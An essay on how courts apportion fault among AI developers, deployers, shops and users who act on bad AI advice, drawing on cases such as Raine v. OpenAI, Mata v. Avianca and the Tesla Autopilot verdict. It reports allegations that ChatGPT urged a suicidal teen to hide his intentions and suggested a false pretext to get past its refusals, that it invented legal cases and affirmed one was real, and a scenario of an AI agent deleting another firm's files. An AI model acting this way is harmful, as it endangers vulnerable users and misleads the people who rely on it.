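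| Misused the app foreseeably | Gives a false age, at 15, to get a crash diet | May reduce it |
| Misused the app unforeseeably | Asks for a fake soup for a stage play, then eats it | Usually defeats it |
| Knowingly accepted the risk | Learns that the chemical is poisonous and swallows some for a bet | Defeats it in some courts, reduces it in others |

A company has to account for misuse that it can foresee. In *LeBouef v. Goodyear* (1980), a drunk man drove a Mercury Cougar at more than 100 miles an hour on tyres that were unsafe above 85, and a tyre failed. A federal appeals court held that Ford should have warned drivers about the tyres, partly because it had advertised the car's high performance. In California, misuse is a complete defence only if it was so extraordinary that the company could not reasonably have foreseen it, and the company has to prove this.

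A person knowingly accepts a risk only if they know the actual danger. In the English case of *Morris v. Murray* (1990), a man spent an afternoon drinking with a friend and then went flying with him in the friend's light aircraft, which crashed. The Court of Appeal rejected the passenger's claim entirely because he knew how drunk the pilot was. Someone who has read that AI can make mistakes knows much less than that passenger did. Similarly, restaurant customers know that food poisoning sometimes happens, but they don't give up their right to sue by eating there.

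### What makes reliance reasonable

Reliance is reasonable if a careful person in the user's position would have trusted the advice. That depends largely on how the company presents the system, including its name and advertising. According to Bernard and Hendrix, the eight states that sued OpenAI in October 2026 allege that the company falsely presented ChatGPT as "trustworthy and reliable". If the states prove this, OpenAI will find it harder to argue that users were careless to believe ChatGPT.

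Sincere trust is not always reasonable. Sam Nelson, the student who died of an overdose, told his mother that ChatGPT had access to "everything on the Internet" and so "had to be right". Ars Technica's *"Will I be OK?" Teen died after ChatGPT pushed deadly mix* (2026) takes this from his parents' complaint. The remark is strong evidence that he relied on ChatGPT. But he was answering his mother, who had asked whether the chatbot was always reliable, so OpenAI can point out that she had given him a reason to doubt it.

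American courts generally compare a child with a careful child of the same age, intelligence and experience, so it could matter whether Nelson was still at school when he formed that belief. Courts usually hold a mentally ill adult to the ordinary standard when he injures someone else, but some are more lenient when he is only seeking compensation for his own injury. Expertise counts against the user. A chemist who seasons food with a pool chemical has less excuse than a bus driver who does the same, and a company could argue that the man in the bromide case should have known better because he had studied nutrition.

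The taskforce's draft statement did not discuss contributory negligence, as Mishcon de Reya note, but the final version of July 2026 has a section on it. The taskforce sees no reason in principle why the ordinary rules should not apply to AI. A court can reduce compensation by as much as it thinks "just and equitable", depending on how serious the claimant's fault was and how much it contributed to the harm, but the defence never defeats a claim completely. The taskforce's examples of fault are ignoring a system's instructions and warnings, and failing to step in when errors first appear.

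It also gives the example of a driver whose AI-suggested route crosses soft, tidal sands. He knows the sands are likely to be hazardous but drives across anyway, gets stuck, and claims the cost of recovering his car. The law firm Stevens & Bolton quotes the taskforce's view that a reduction is appropriate "where it is obvious that the consequences of an AI error will be serious". This is an easy case because the driver knew about the hazard. Most people who follow bad advice don't know it is bad, and a court has to decide whether they should have found out.

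For that harder question, Bishop and Richards-Gaskin pick out two themes in the statement: whether the user is a business and how far the user verified the output. The taskforce thinks private individuals are less likely to be at fault than businesses, which makes sense because a business can pay someone to check. But how hard it is to check and how dangerous it is not to check matter more than whether the user is a business. Reading the label on a tub takes ten seconds and could prevent a poisoning, so even a tired home cook should do it. Checking whether a salt substitute is safe with a particular kidney condition may take an appointment with a doctor.

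### *Raine v. OpenAI*

Adam Raine began using ChatGPT for schoolwork in September 2024 and died by suicide on 11 April 2025, aged 16. In Edelson PC's *First Amended Complaint*, his parents allege that ChatGPT became his closest confidant, gave him information about suicide methods and discouraged him from confiding in his family. When he wrote that he wanted someone to notice and stop him, it allegedly urged him to keep the evidence hidden.

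The parents blame OpenAI's design choices. They allege that in May 2024 the company stopped telling ChatGPT to refuse to discuss self-harm and instead told it never to "change or quit the conversation", though it also told it not to encourage self-harm. They also allege that in February 2025 OpenAI removed suicide and self-harm from its list of disallowed content. Adam's use rose from a few dozen chats a day in January to more than 300 a day by April. According to Arshad (2025), in *Lawyers for parents who claim ChatGPT encouraged their son to kill himself*, Adam mentioned suicide 213 times and ChatGPT mentioned it 1,275 times, while OpenAI's systems identified 377 messages as self-harm content.

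OpenAI filed its answer on 25 November 2025 and denied that ChatGPT caused the death. According to Carrier Management (2025), the company said that ChatGPT had directed Adam to crisis resources and trusted people more than 100 times, and that he had told it about significant risk factors, including recurring suicidal thoughts, from several years before he used it. He had also told the chatbot that people he turned to for help ignored him. OpenAI's *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025) argues that the original complaint quoted selected parts of the chats that needed more context.

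OpenAI also relied on its terms of use, which, according to Gizmodo, prohibit use by minors without a parent's permission, use for suicide or self-harm, and bypassing safety measures. The company attributed the harm at least partly to Adam's "misuse, unauthorised use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use", as quoted in TechSpot's *OpenAI blames teen's suicide on his "misuse" of ChatGPT*. The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, called the filing disturbing and said that OpenAI "tries to find fault in everyone else". He said it was blaming Adam for using ChatGPT "in the very way it was programmed to act". The case is now part of the coordinated litigation in San Francisco, and no jury has heard it.

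The 100 referrals help OpenAI argue that Adam had been told where to find help. But each one also suggests that ChatGPT's software had detected a danger, and the conversation still continued. A barman who keeps serving a customer after telling him he has had enough is not being careful, however often he repeats the warning. The number is also hard to interpret without the surrounding messages, because a referral would be worth much less if the next reply discouraged Adam from talking to his mother.

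The earlier risk factors don't count as fault. Under the old rule that a defendant must take the victim as it finds him, a person's vulnerability doesn't excuse the company that injures him. Adam's history is still relevant to causation, since OpenAI can argue that he might have died even without ChatGPT. But he had told ChatGPT about that history, which makes it harder for the company to argue that nothing distinguished him from other teenagers using ChatGPT for homework.

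The terms of use are OpenAI's weakest argument on foreseeability. Forbidding a use doesn't make it unforeseeable, and companies usually forbid things because they expect people to do them. If OpenAI instructed its model on how to respond to suicidal users, it expected some users to be suicidal. The rule against bypassing safeguards helps OpenAI more if Adam deceived the system. The New York Times reported in August 2025 that Adam had got past some refusals with a false explanation, and that ChatGPT had given him the idea.

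If a jury finds OpenAI liable, it may also have to decide whether Adam's own conduct should reduce his parents' compensation. Courts have disagreed about this in cases of suicide and self-harm. In *Reeves*, the case about the prisoner in a London police cell, the House of Lords cut the compensation by half. In *Cowan v. Doering* (1988), where a patient had jumped from a hospital window, New Jersey's Supreme Court refused any reduction because the hospital had a duty to protect her from harming herself. If OpenAI had a duty to protect Adam, a child who had told its product what he was thinking, the New Jersey approach is better, because it makes little sense to require protection from self-harm and then reduce the compensation for a victim who needed it.

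### Disclaimers on a product designed to be trusted

According to Stocktwits' *OpenAI Pushes Back In Teen Suicide Lawsuit*, OpenAI's terms state that use of ChatGPT is "at your sole risk" and that users will not rely on its output as a sole source of truth. Such a clause can serve both as a contract term meant to waive the user's right to sue and as a warning about the product.

The contract term does little to limit claims for physical injury. Under the Third Restatement, a disclaimer does not bar or reduce a valid product liability claim for harm to a person caused by a new product. English consumer law prevents a business from excluding liability for death or injury caused by its negligence. The dinner guest also never agreed to the term.

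A warning can still make a user's reliance less reasonable, but only if the user was likely to see it and could act on it. Warnings in answers have become rarer. Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025), in *A systematic analysis of declining medical safety messaging in generative AI models*, put health questions to successive language models. About 26% of the answers in 2022 contained a medical disclaimer, compared with fewer than 1% in 2025. Some of this decline may be harmless, because users would soon ignore a reminder beside every answer about a headache. But if a warning appears only in the terms of use, almost nobody will see it when they are deciding what medicine to take.

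A general disclaimer is also too demanding. Users who took OpenAI's clause literally would check every answer against another source, and many would then have little reason to ask ChatGPT at all. The companies know that people don't check every answer. If a chatbot remembers a user's troubles and replies warmly at any hour, the user has reasons to trust it, and a sentence in the terms cannot remove them.

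A disclaimer should therefore count against a user who, once warned, could easily have caught the mistake, such as an accountant who copies a tax rate without looking it up. It should count for very little when the company designed or advertised the product for people who can't check its answers. Bishop and Richards-Gaskin advise organisations to tell users that their chatbots may be inaccurate. Organisations should do this, but such a warning would not have made the nutrition company's recommendation of pool cleaner acceptable.

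### Lawyers and doctors

Professionals are supposed to be able to check AI advice. Steven Schwartz, a New York lawyer, is a well-known example of one who didn't. His client, Roberto Mata, had sued the airline Avianca over an alleged injury during a flight, and Avianca argued that he had sued too late. Schwartz asked ChatGPT for court decisions that would help, and it made up several, which he used in a brief. When he asked whether one of them was real, ChatGPT answered that it was.

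In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), Judge Kevin Castel ordered Schwartz, the colleague who had signed the brief and their firm to pay a $5,000 penalty. He wrote that using a reliable AI tool was not inherently improper, but that lawyers have a gatekeeping role. He penalised them for bad faith because they had stood by the cases after Avianca and the court questioned whether the cases existed.

Schwartz said he "just never could imagine that ChatGPT would fabricate cases" and took it for a kind of search engine, as quoted by Pearson, in *Whodunit?*. That was a little easier to believe in early 2023 than it would be now, but it does not explain why he did not look for the decisions in a legal database. Yao attributes the mistake partly to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output too readily. The cook made a similar mistake, but he had gone to the app because he knew nothing about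 salt substitutes, while checking legal authorities was Schwartz's job.

*Mata* concerned what lawyers owe a court. If an invented case had cost a client a good claim, the client could sue the lawyer for malpractice, and the lawyer would have great difficulty passing the loss on to OpenAI. (Mata himself probably lost nothing through the invented cases, because the judge agreed with Avianca that his lawsuit was too late.)

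Doctors have a harder time checking AI advice than Schwartz did, because they can't look up the right diagnosis in a database. The Federation of State Medical Boards, which represents American licensing bodies, advised in 2024 that doctors remain responsible for decisions they make with AI and should be ready to explain why they followed its advice. The American Medical Association, which represents doctors and so has an interest in who is held liable, argues that developers of autonomous clinical systems should accept liability when those systems fail.

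English doctors may also be liable if they don't use AI. Mills & Reeve describe the taskforce's example of a radiologist who fails to use a reasonably priced system that is highly effective at finding tumours. A doctor may therefore have to use the system and recognise when it is wrong, which is difficult when it is usually right.

In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Thomas Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to grade 50 breast X-rays with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system, some of them intentionally wrong. Inexperienced radiologists chose the right grade in about 80% of cases when the suggestion was correct and 20% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82% and about 46%.

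Training in AI may not stop users from relying on wrong advice. In a 2025 trial by Qazi and colleagues, 44 doctors in Pakistan diagnosed six written cases with ChatGPT's advice available. All had just completed at least 20 hours of AI training, in which they were taught that language models make mistakes. For one group, the researchers planted errors in half of the advice. That group scored 73% for diagnostic reasoning, against 85% for the group with sound advice. The trial was small and involved no real patients.

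Jurors may make it risky for a doctor to disagree with an AI. Bernstein and colleagues (2025) told American participants about a hypothetical lawsuit against a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed. When no AI was involved, 56% sided with the patient. The figure was 50% when the AI had also missed the bleed, and 73% when the AI had found it and the radiologist had disagreed. A radiologist who knew these results might accept an AI suggestion she doubted.

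### The moral crumple zone

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish compares some human operators of automated systems to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. These operators take the blame when the system fails, even though they have only limited control over it. She argues that this protects the technology and the company behind it at the operator's expense. One of her examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. Early accounts stressed operator error, but a control room light had misled the staff. It showed only that the system had signaled a valve to close, not whether the valve had closed.

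A later example is the Uber test car that killed Elaine Herzberg in Arizona in 2018. The safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, had been looking at her phone. Prosecutors decided in 2019 not to charge Uber, and Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. She bore some of the responsibility, since an attentive driver could probably have avoided the collision. But Uber had disabled the car's automatic emergency braking while the computer was driving, and federal investigators also criticised the company's supervision of its drivers. People are bad at monitoring a machine that almost never needs intervention, and Uber had chosen to make the car's safety depend on their doing so.

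The nutrition company could create the same situation by hiring a dietitian to approve the app's answers. If she reviews 600 answers in an eight-hour day, she has 48 seconds for each. If one answer in 10,000 recommends something poisonous, she will see one about every 17 working days. When she misses it, the company can point to her approval. She may well have been careless, since she was employed to catch the error, but the company set her pace. A court should ask what she could realistically have caught before it treats her approval as the main cause of the poisoning. Her employer would ordinarily be vicariously liable for her mistake, but a self-employed doctor or lawyer has no employer to share the liability.

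Long use of AI may also weaken the skills people need to check it. In a 2025 study of four Polish clinics, Budzyń and colleagues compared colonoscopies that doctors performed without AI before and after the clinics introduced it. Doctors found precancerous growths in 28% of these colonoscopies before and 22% after. The study was observational, so something else may have caused the drop. If the effect is real, a hospital that relies on its doctors to correct the software should give them regular practice without it.

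### The cook as defendant and as patient

If the guest sues the cook, the court asks whether a careful person would have served that dinner. The tub came from a shop's pool section and presumably had a warning on it. Most juries would probably find that the cook should have questioned using a pool-cleaning product as seasoning. He also had to be particularly careful because the guest could not see the label. The cook would then be liable alongside any company that had been careless.

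Pearson would protect him by shielding people who use AI negligently, but not those who are reckless or mean harm. His example is an elderly blogger who unknowingly repeats slander generated by an AI system. The shield is attractive there, but in the salt case it would stop an innocent guest from suing the person who put poison on the table, and if the companies also had a defence, the guest would get no compensation.

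Suppose the cook ate alone and sues the companies himself. His failure to heed the label now reduces his compensation. The company would still have trouble putting most of the blame on him, because it had invited people who know little about chemistry to ask it what to eat.

A small change in the conversation could make the user much less blameworthy. Suppose he had noticed the poison symbol on the tub and asked the app about it, and the app had answered that the symbol applied only to large amounts. He would have checked his doubt, roughly as a careful person would, but with the source of the bad advice. If he had instead called a poison centre, learned the truth and eaten the chemical to prove a point, he would have knowingly accepted the risk.

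In the real bromide case, a court might reasonably reduce the man's compensation because he decided to start taking bromide. A company could also say that he should have stopped when he began to feel ill. Bromide poisoning can cause confusion and paranoia, so the court should be slower to blame him for continuing once the poison had begun to affect his judgement.

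## Dividing fault into percentages and payments

After a court decides who is liable, a jury (in England, a judge) assigns each party a percentage of the fault, and local law determines how much each must pay based on those percentages. The poisoned guest could receive $600,000 in one American state and $1,000,000 in another, even with the same percentages.

### How jurors reach a percentage

The American Law Institute wrote the apportionment volume of its *Restatement of the Law Third, Torts* after nearly every state had begun to compare the parties' faults. Under the volume's approach, jurors weigh the nature of each party's conduct, including whether the party knew about the risk, was indifferent to it or intended the harm. They also weigh the strength of the causal connection between that conduct and the injury. An earlier Alaska bill, *SB 899* (1982), used very similar factors, and English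 judges weigh blameworthiness and "causative potency".

Suppose the developer had heard that its model sometimes recommended pool chemicals and was slow to correct it. The deployer never tested its app on food questions. The shop ignored three reviews from customers who had eaten the chemical, and the user didn't read the label. A jury might assign 20% of the fault to the developer, 30% to the deployer, 10% to the shop and 40% to the user. The user gets the most because he had the warning in his hand, and the deployer gets more than the developer because it chose to sell dietary advice. Another jury could assign 50% to the deployer and 20% to the user, and nobody could prove that division wrong.

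The causal factor is the less clear of the two, because all four steps were equally necessary. Strassfeld's *Causal Comparisons* examines several meanings of the claim that one cause was more important than another. Lawyers usually argue about how much a party's conduct raised the risk and how many other decisions came between that conduct and the injury. The app's answer turned a negligible risk of poisoning into a serious one, while the shop's silence only left that serious risk in place.

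People who hear the same facts can assign very different percentages. Votruba (2020), in *Dividing Responsibility*, asked 210 Americans about a driver who was speeding in fog and hit a bus that had run out of petrol and was partly blocking the road. They divided responsibility between his driving, the weather, the bus, luck and anything else. Those who thought him negligent gave him 63% on average, but their answers ran from 0 to 100, and about a quarter gave him less than half. Nearly four in five chose a multiple of ten. They answered alone, and discussion, as in a jury, might have brought their answers closer together.

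Judges also disagree about how to divide fault. In *Jackson v. Murray* (2015), a car hit a 13-year-old girl in Scotland who had stepped out from behind a school minibus. The trial judge reduced her compensation by 90%. The appeal court changed the reduction to 70%, and the UK Supreme Court changed it to 50%.

### When the user cannot pay

Under several liability, the developer owes the guest $200,000, the deployer $300,000 and the shop $100,000. If the user has no money, the guest recovers $600,000 and bears his $400,000 share herself, although she did nothing wrong.

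Under joint and several liability, she can collect the whole $1,000,000 from any one of the four, including the shop, but she can't collect it twice. In Pennsylvania, full payment by one wrongdoer ended the claim against the others, according to *A Critique of the Restatement (Third), Apportionment* (2000).

Some states instead divide the missing share among the parties who can pay. The three companies have 60 points of fault between them, so the developer bears 20/60 of the loss, the deployer 30/60 and the shop 10/60.

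| Rule, if the user has no money | Developer | Deployer | Shop | Guest receives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Several liability | $200,000 | $300,000 | $100,000 | $600,000 |
| Joint and several, guest collects from the deployer | $0 at first | $1,000,000 at first | $0 at first | $1,000,000 |
| Reallocation of the user's share | $333,333 | $500,000 | $166,667 | $1,000,000 |

In their study of mock jurors, Nguyen and colleagues collect legal examples of reallocation. In *Paradise Valley Hospital v. Schlossman* (1983), a California court split a missing share in proportion to fault rather than equally, so parties with 10% and 40% of the fault ended up with 20% and 80% of the liability. A claimant who was partly at fault may also have to absorb some of the missing share. In *Ambriz v. Kress* (1983), an injured driver with 20% of the fault bore two thirds of an insolvent party's share, and a defendant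 with 10% bore the other third.

The Restatement describes five systems and leaves the choice to each state. Many states combine them. In Pennsylvania, a party is generally liable for the whole loss only if it has at least 60% of the fault. In *Spencer v. Johnson* (2021), a jury assigned 19% of the fault to an employee and 45% to his employer. The court added the two shares because an employer is legally responsible for its employees' acts, and the total of 64% made the employer liable for the whole loss. If the developer and deployer in the salt example were a single company, its share would be 50%, still below the 60% threshold.

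California makes each defendant jointly liable for economic losses, such as medical bills, but only severally liable for pain and other non-economic harm. The guest's $1,000,000 is all medical costs and lost earnings, so any liable company would owe all of it. If she also won $500,000 for pain, a careless deployer would owe only its 30% share, or $150,000. Businesses that supplied the same defective product are generally jointly liable for both kinds of loss, which gives the guest another reason to argue that the app is a product.

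A lawyer who had taught tort law argued in testimony to the Pennsylvania General Assembly (2011) that joint liability lost its justification when states adopted comparative fault, because jurors can now divide blame and nobody should pay for more than their own part. This argument is good when the claimant was also careless, but it is less persuasive in the guest's case, because somebody has to bear the user's $400,000 and each company's carelessness was necessary for her entire injury.

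The shop has a stronger complaint than the deployer, because joint liability could make the shop pay ten times its share. Joint liability also gives claimants a reason to add a rich defendant on a weak legal theory. Reallocation solves most of these problems, because the guest recovers her full damages and the shop never owes more than $166,667 unless another company fails to pay.

### When the injured person shares the fault

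Now suppose the user ate alone and claims $1,000,000 himself. His fault is still 40%. Under pure comparative fault, he loses 40% of his compensation and can recover $600,000. Under contributory negligence, he recovers nothing, and the same would be true if his fault were only 1%. Votruba lists Alabama, Maryland, North Carolina, Virginia and the District of Columbia as the places that still use this rule.

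Most states use a compromise called modified comparative fault, which reduces compensation by the injured person's share of the fault but denies it entirely if that share passes a threshold. If the jury put the user's fault at 55%, he would recover $450,000 under the pure rule and nothing in a state with a 50% bar. In 2019 Votruba counted twelve states with the pure rule, but Florida adopted a bar in 2023 and Louisiana's took effect in 2026.

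Some states bar payment to claimants who bear too much of the fault, but they disagree about a claimant whose fault is exactly 50%. Ten of those on Votruba's list refused any payment, while a larger group allowed half the damages. This difference could easily decide a case, since about 16% of her participants who thought the driver negligent assigned him exactly 50% of the fault.

It also matters whose fault the court compares with the claimant's. Most states with a bar add the defendants together, so the user's 40% is less than the companies' 60% and he recovers $600,000. In an ordinary negligence case in Wisconsin, the court compares him with each defendant separately. He was more at fault than the developer, the deployer or the shop, so he would recover nothing. But if one company had trained the model and run the app, its 50% would exceed his 40%, and it would owe him $500,000. Whether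 two companies count as one can therefore be worth half a million dollars to him. (The Alaska bill let the court treat several persons as a single party.)

### Contribution and settlement

Suppose the guest collects her $1,000,000 from the shop under joint and several liability. The shop can then claim contribution from the others. It gets $200,000 from the developer and $300,000 from the deployer, but nothing from the user, who has no money. The shop has therefore paid half the loss, though it had only 10% of the fault. If the court divides the user's share among the companies, the shop recovers $833,333 and bears $166,667.

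Open Casebook's *Uniform Contribution Among Tortfeasors Act (1955)* introduces a model law that many states adopted in whole or in part, under which liable parties contribute equally to the loss, regardless of fault. Each of the three companies would then pay $333,333. A committee file of the Alaska Legislature describes a later proposal to replace equal shares with shares based on fault. Fault-based shares make more sense once a jury has already worked out the percentages.

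Most defendants settle before a verdict, and the court must then decide how much the settlement reduces what the others owe. Suppose the guest settles with the developer for $50,000, and a jury later puts the developer's fault at 20%. Some states subtract the dollars, so the remaining parties are jointly liable for $950,000. Others subtract the percentage, so the remaining parties owe $800,000 and the guest receives $850,000. If she had settled for $350,000, she would receive $1,000,000 under the first method and $1,150,000 under the second.

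Subtracting the dollar amount of a settlement lets the guest and the developer settle cheaply at the deployer's expense, so judges have to check that settlements were made in good faith. If the court instead subtracts the developer's percentage of fault, the guest, who agreed to the deal, keeps any gain or bears any loss from it. The US Supreme Court chose the percentage method for maritime cases in *McDermott v. AmClyde* (1994), after a crane accident that caused $2.1 million of damage. AmClyde, with 32% of the fault, owed 32% of the loss, or $672,000, even though other companies had settled for $1 million.

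### Absent parties and the Tesla verdict

A jury may have to assign fault to someone who isn't in the courtroom. Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025) describes a case that somewhat resembles a dispute over AI advice, because a company's software and a careless user together hurt other people. George McGee was driving a Tesla with Autopilot on when he dropped his phone. While he looked for it, the car ran a stop sign at about 60 miles an hour and hit a parked vehicle. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon and seriously injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

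In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami assigned 67% of the fault to McGee, who had already settled and was not a defendant, and 33% to Tesla. The jury valued the whole loss at about $129 million, so Tesla's share of the compensation was $42.6 million. Florida has several liability, so the victims could not collect McGee's share from Tesla, and they bore whatever his settlement did not cover. The jury also awarded $200 million in punitive damages, all of which Tesla must pay despite its 33% share of fault.

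Tesla had turned down an offer to settle for $60 million, according to Autoblog's *Tesla Fails to Overturn $243 Million Verdict in Fatal Autopilot Crash*. The trial judge later refused to set the verdict aside, and Tesla appealed. In July 2026 the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked the appeals court to overturn the verdict or at least cut the punitive damages to three times the compensatory damages, as the Chinese news site ifeng reported in *Attorneys General of Three States Ask for Verdict to Be Overturned* (2026). Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, argues in his brief that excessive damages discourage useful innovation.

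Marquette University Law School points out that most fatal Autopilot crashes have killed the driver. If McGee had been the victim and still 67% at fault, his family would have recovered nothing in most states. Blaming the user therefore helps a company much more when the user is also the claimant.

A defendant in a state with several liability owes less each time it shifts some of the fault to an absent person. Suppose the nutrition company persuades the jury to assign 20% of the fault to an unknown blogger whose web page also recommended the chemical, and the jury reduces the other shares proportionally. The developer now has 16%, the deployer 24%, the shop 8% and the user 32%. If nobody can find the blogger and the user still has no money, the guest receives $480,000 instead of $600,000.

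ALEC's *Comparative Fault Act*, a model law from a group of conservative state legislators and businesses, counts absent people when dividing fault so that the named parties do not get "artificially high percentages". This is reasonable, because the deployer shouldn't pay for the blogger's fault just because the blogger is hard to find. But an absent person has no lawyer in court, and every defendant has a reason to exaggerate that person's part. ALEC's *Fair Share Act*, another model law, lets a judge strike out the absent person's name unless the defendant has enough evidence to raise a genuine dispute about that person's responsibility. Courts should require at least that much evidence before letting a company reduce its share by pointing to something a user may have read online.

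### Careless companies and deliberate wrongdoers

In the earlier example, a cook tells the app that he wants to make his guest ill. Almost any company looks only slightly blameworthy next to a poisoner, so a jury might assign 90% of the fault to the cook and 10% to the deployer. Under several liability, the deployer would pay $100,000 of the guest's $1,000,000 loss, and it would pay less the more wicked the cook seemed. Even if its superseding cause defence failed, the deployer would still avoid most of the payment that the defence would have spared it.

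Bublick (2003), in *The End Game of Tort Reform*, warned about this effect. Her main example is *Brandon v. County of Richardson*, which arose from the murder of Brandon Teena, a young transgender man in Nebraska. He had reported to the sheriff that two men had raped him and threatened to kill him. The sheriff questioned him abusively and arrested nobody, and the men killed him within the week. When his mother sued the county, the trial judge assigned 85% of the responsibility for $80,000 of non-economic damages to the murderers and 1% to the victim. After adding a small sum for economic losses, he ordered the county to pay $17,360.97. The Nebraska Supreme Court reversed the division in 2001. It held that the state's statute did not allow courts to compare careless wrongdoers with intentional ones, and it removed the 1% assigned to the victim.

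According to Bublick, most courts that had faced the question refused to compare a careless party's fault with a deliberate wrongdoer's, but a growing minority allowed it. Courts in the majority reason that deliberate harm differs in kind from carelessness, and that a party whose duty was to guard against a crime shouldn't pay less because the crime happened. Courts in the minority see a difference of degree that a jury can handle, and think it unfair for a careless party to pay a criminal's share. In 2001, for example, North Dakota's highest court let a jury compare the fault of a YMCA that had failed to expel a threatening member with that of the member, who later shot someone.

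The majority's argument about duty is the strongest of these. If the app should have refused to help a poisoner, the poisoner's large share of the fault is a strange reason to excuse the deployer from most of the damages. Bublick adds that comparing fault can also unintentionally reduce what the criminal owes.

Under the Restatement, the jury may compare a careless party's fault with an intentional wrongdoer's, but a party that carelessly failed to protect someone from the specific risk of an intentional wrong is jointly liable for the wrongdoer's share. The deployer would owe the guest $1,000,000 and could claim $900,000 from the cook, though that claim may be worth little.

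How much the lawsuits over violence are worth could depend on whether juries may assign part of the fault to the attacker. In *Merrill Crossings v. McDonald* (1997), a case about a man shot in a Walmart car park, Florida's Supreme Court refused to let the store reduce its liability by having the jury assign fault to the gunman. Florida's legislature changed the rule for property owners in 2023. If the older rule still covers other businesses, OpenAI may be unable to have a jury assign fault to the Florida State University gunman. In California, the jury in *Weidenfeller v. Star & Garter* (1991) assigned 75% of the fault to an attacker, 20% to a bar with poor security and 5% to the injured customer, and the bar paid only its share of the non-economic damages. OpenAI would presumably ask for a similar division between itself and Stein-Erik Soelberg if the estate of his mother, Suzanne Adams,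 won its case.

### Mock jurors and the machine's share

Verdict forms have no line for assigning fault to an AI system. The November 2026 experiment by Nguyen and colleagues tested what happens to the blame that people would have assigned to the system. Each of the 199 participants judged two of four invented accidents, and the victim lost $100,000 in every one.

| Accident | What happened | Answers that blamed the AI |
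|---|---|---|
| Fake kidnapping | A fan cloned an influencer's voice and shared the recordings, and a scammer used one to deceive her husband | 15.6% |
| Weight-loss plan | A man passed on an AI diet plan to a friend with a kidney condition and suggested fasting as well | 9.5% |
| Leaked manuscript | An editor uploaded a novelist's draft, and the AI later reproduced parts of it for strangers | 39.6% |
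| Data loss | An AI agent asked to fix a restaurant's website deleted another business's files | 37.1% |

In the first phase, participants divided fault among a list of parties that included the AI system, and in the second they did so with the AI system removed. In the third, the researchers taught them rules for converting fault into payments, and a calculator showed the financial effect of every percentage they entered.

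Thirty-six percent of participants blamed the AI at least once. They did so much more often when the researchers had written the scenario so that the AI helped cause the loss. In the kidnapping case, nobody could tell whether the scammer had used the one recording made with AI. In the weight-loss case, a doctor testified that the AI's plan was safe and that the fasting had done the damage. Participants who thought of everyday AI systems as having plans or feelings were hardly more likely than others to blame the AI.

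Participants disagreed about how to divide fault between the AI and its company. One gave the AI agent 65% of the fault for the deleted files and saw no reason to blame the company separately, because it "wasn't directly involved in the deletion". Another gave the AI only part of the blame for the leak, because the deployer was responsible for teaching it not to repeat confidential text.

The researchers measured the shift of blame against two benchmarks. Suppose a juror in a simplified salt case gives the guest 10%, the deployer 30%, the user 40% and the AI 20%. If the deployer absorbs the AI's share, the division becomes 10%, 50% and 40%. If everyone's share grows in proportion, each share *s* becomes 100*s*/(100 − 20), which makes 12.5%, 37.5% and 50%. If liability is several, the user has no money and the loss is $1,000,000, the guest would receive $500,000 from the deployer under the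 first division and $375,000 under the second.

If the deployer is expected to take on all of the AI's blame, 71 of the 97 answers that had blamed the AI (73%) moved blame elsewhere, 31 to the user alone, 23 to the victim alone and 17 to both. If the remaining parties' shares are instead expected to grow in proportion, 26 of 95 answers (27%) moved blame to the user or victim beyond that growth, 13 to the user, 10 to the victim and 3 to both. The lower figure is better evidence that people turn against the victim or user, but it may still be a little too high. Some participants may just have changed their minds, and no comparison group repeated the task with the AI still on the form to check for this.

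Participants were better at ranking the parties' fault than at measuring it. When a participant's own answers implied that one party had more reason or ability to prevent the harm than another, that party received at least as much fault in 84% of comparisons. When the answers implied that two parties were alike in these respects, their shares were within ten points of each other only 37% of the time. This fits Votruba's findings, and it makes rules that depend on a single percentage point look arbitrary.

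Earlier studies of how people blame machines had mixed results. Nguyen and colleagues cite one experiment in which people blamed an automated car less than a human driver when both had made mistakes, and another in which they blamed automated drivers more. In a third study, people held both developers and users responsible for harm caused by machines, but expected developers to pay more.

The researchers also tested whether jurors would adjust their percentages to get the victim paid. In the third phase, some participants learned a rule with a threshold, such as contributory negligence or a 50% bar, while others learned only rules without one. Ten of 258 answers crossed the threshold after participants learned about it, nine of them in the victim's favour, compared with 3 of 131 in the other group. None of the four threshold rules had a clear effect by itself. Together, they raised the chance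 of an answer on the victim's side of the threshold by 3.9 percentage points, with a margin of error from 0.3 to 7.6.

A few of the changes that crossed a payment threshold look deliberate. One participant had assigned 50% of the fault to the victim of the data loss, which under the new rule meant no compensation, and then lowered it to 49% while repeating the same reasons. Another raised the AI company's share of fault for the leak from 10% to 51%, exactly enough to make it liable for the whole loss. This participant assumed that the company had told the user the manuscript would be safe, which was not in the story. None of the participants who crossed a threshold and gave reasons mentioned the money.

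Based on these results, Nguyen and colleagues propose joint and several liability for parties that carelessly deploy or use generative AI and together cause an indivisible harm. Nevada and Oregon already make similar exceptions for toxic spills. The researchers conclude that jurors would be unlikely to invent fault to make a rich company pay. But in the relevant group, 2 of 68 answers raised the deployer's share of fault from zero to 10%, which would expose it to nearly the whole loss under joint and several liability.

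The proposal would protect the guest when jurors move the AI's share of the fault to a user who can't pay. It would not help when they move it to the victim, as happened in 23 of the 97 answers. The case for it also depends less on the experiment than the researchers suggest, because a user who can't pay leaves the guest undercompensated whether or not anyone blamed the AI. As worded, the proposal seems not to cover a careless shop that used no AI.

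The evidence about thresholds is weaker than the evidence about blame. Many answers were far from any threshold, and in the contributory negligence cases only 23% fell in the range where the researchers expected the threshold to tempt participants. Participants also didn't know who could afford to pay. Nguyen and colleagues cite Best and Donohue's 2012 study of real verdicts, which found that juries were less likely to put a claimant's fault above 50% in states where that would end the claim. The study was observational, so the cases that reached trial may have differed between states, but it suggests that some real jurors notice the threshold.

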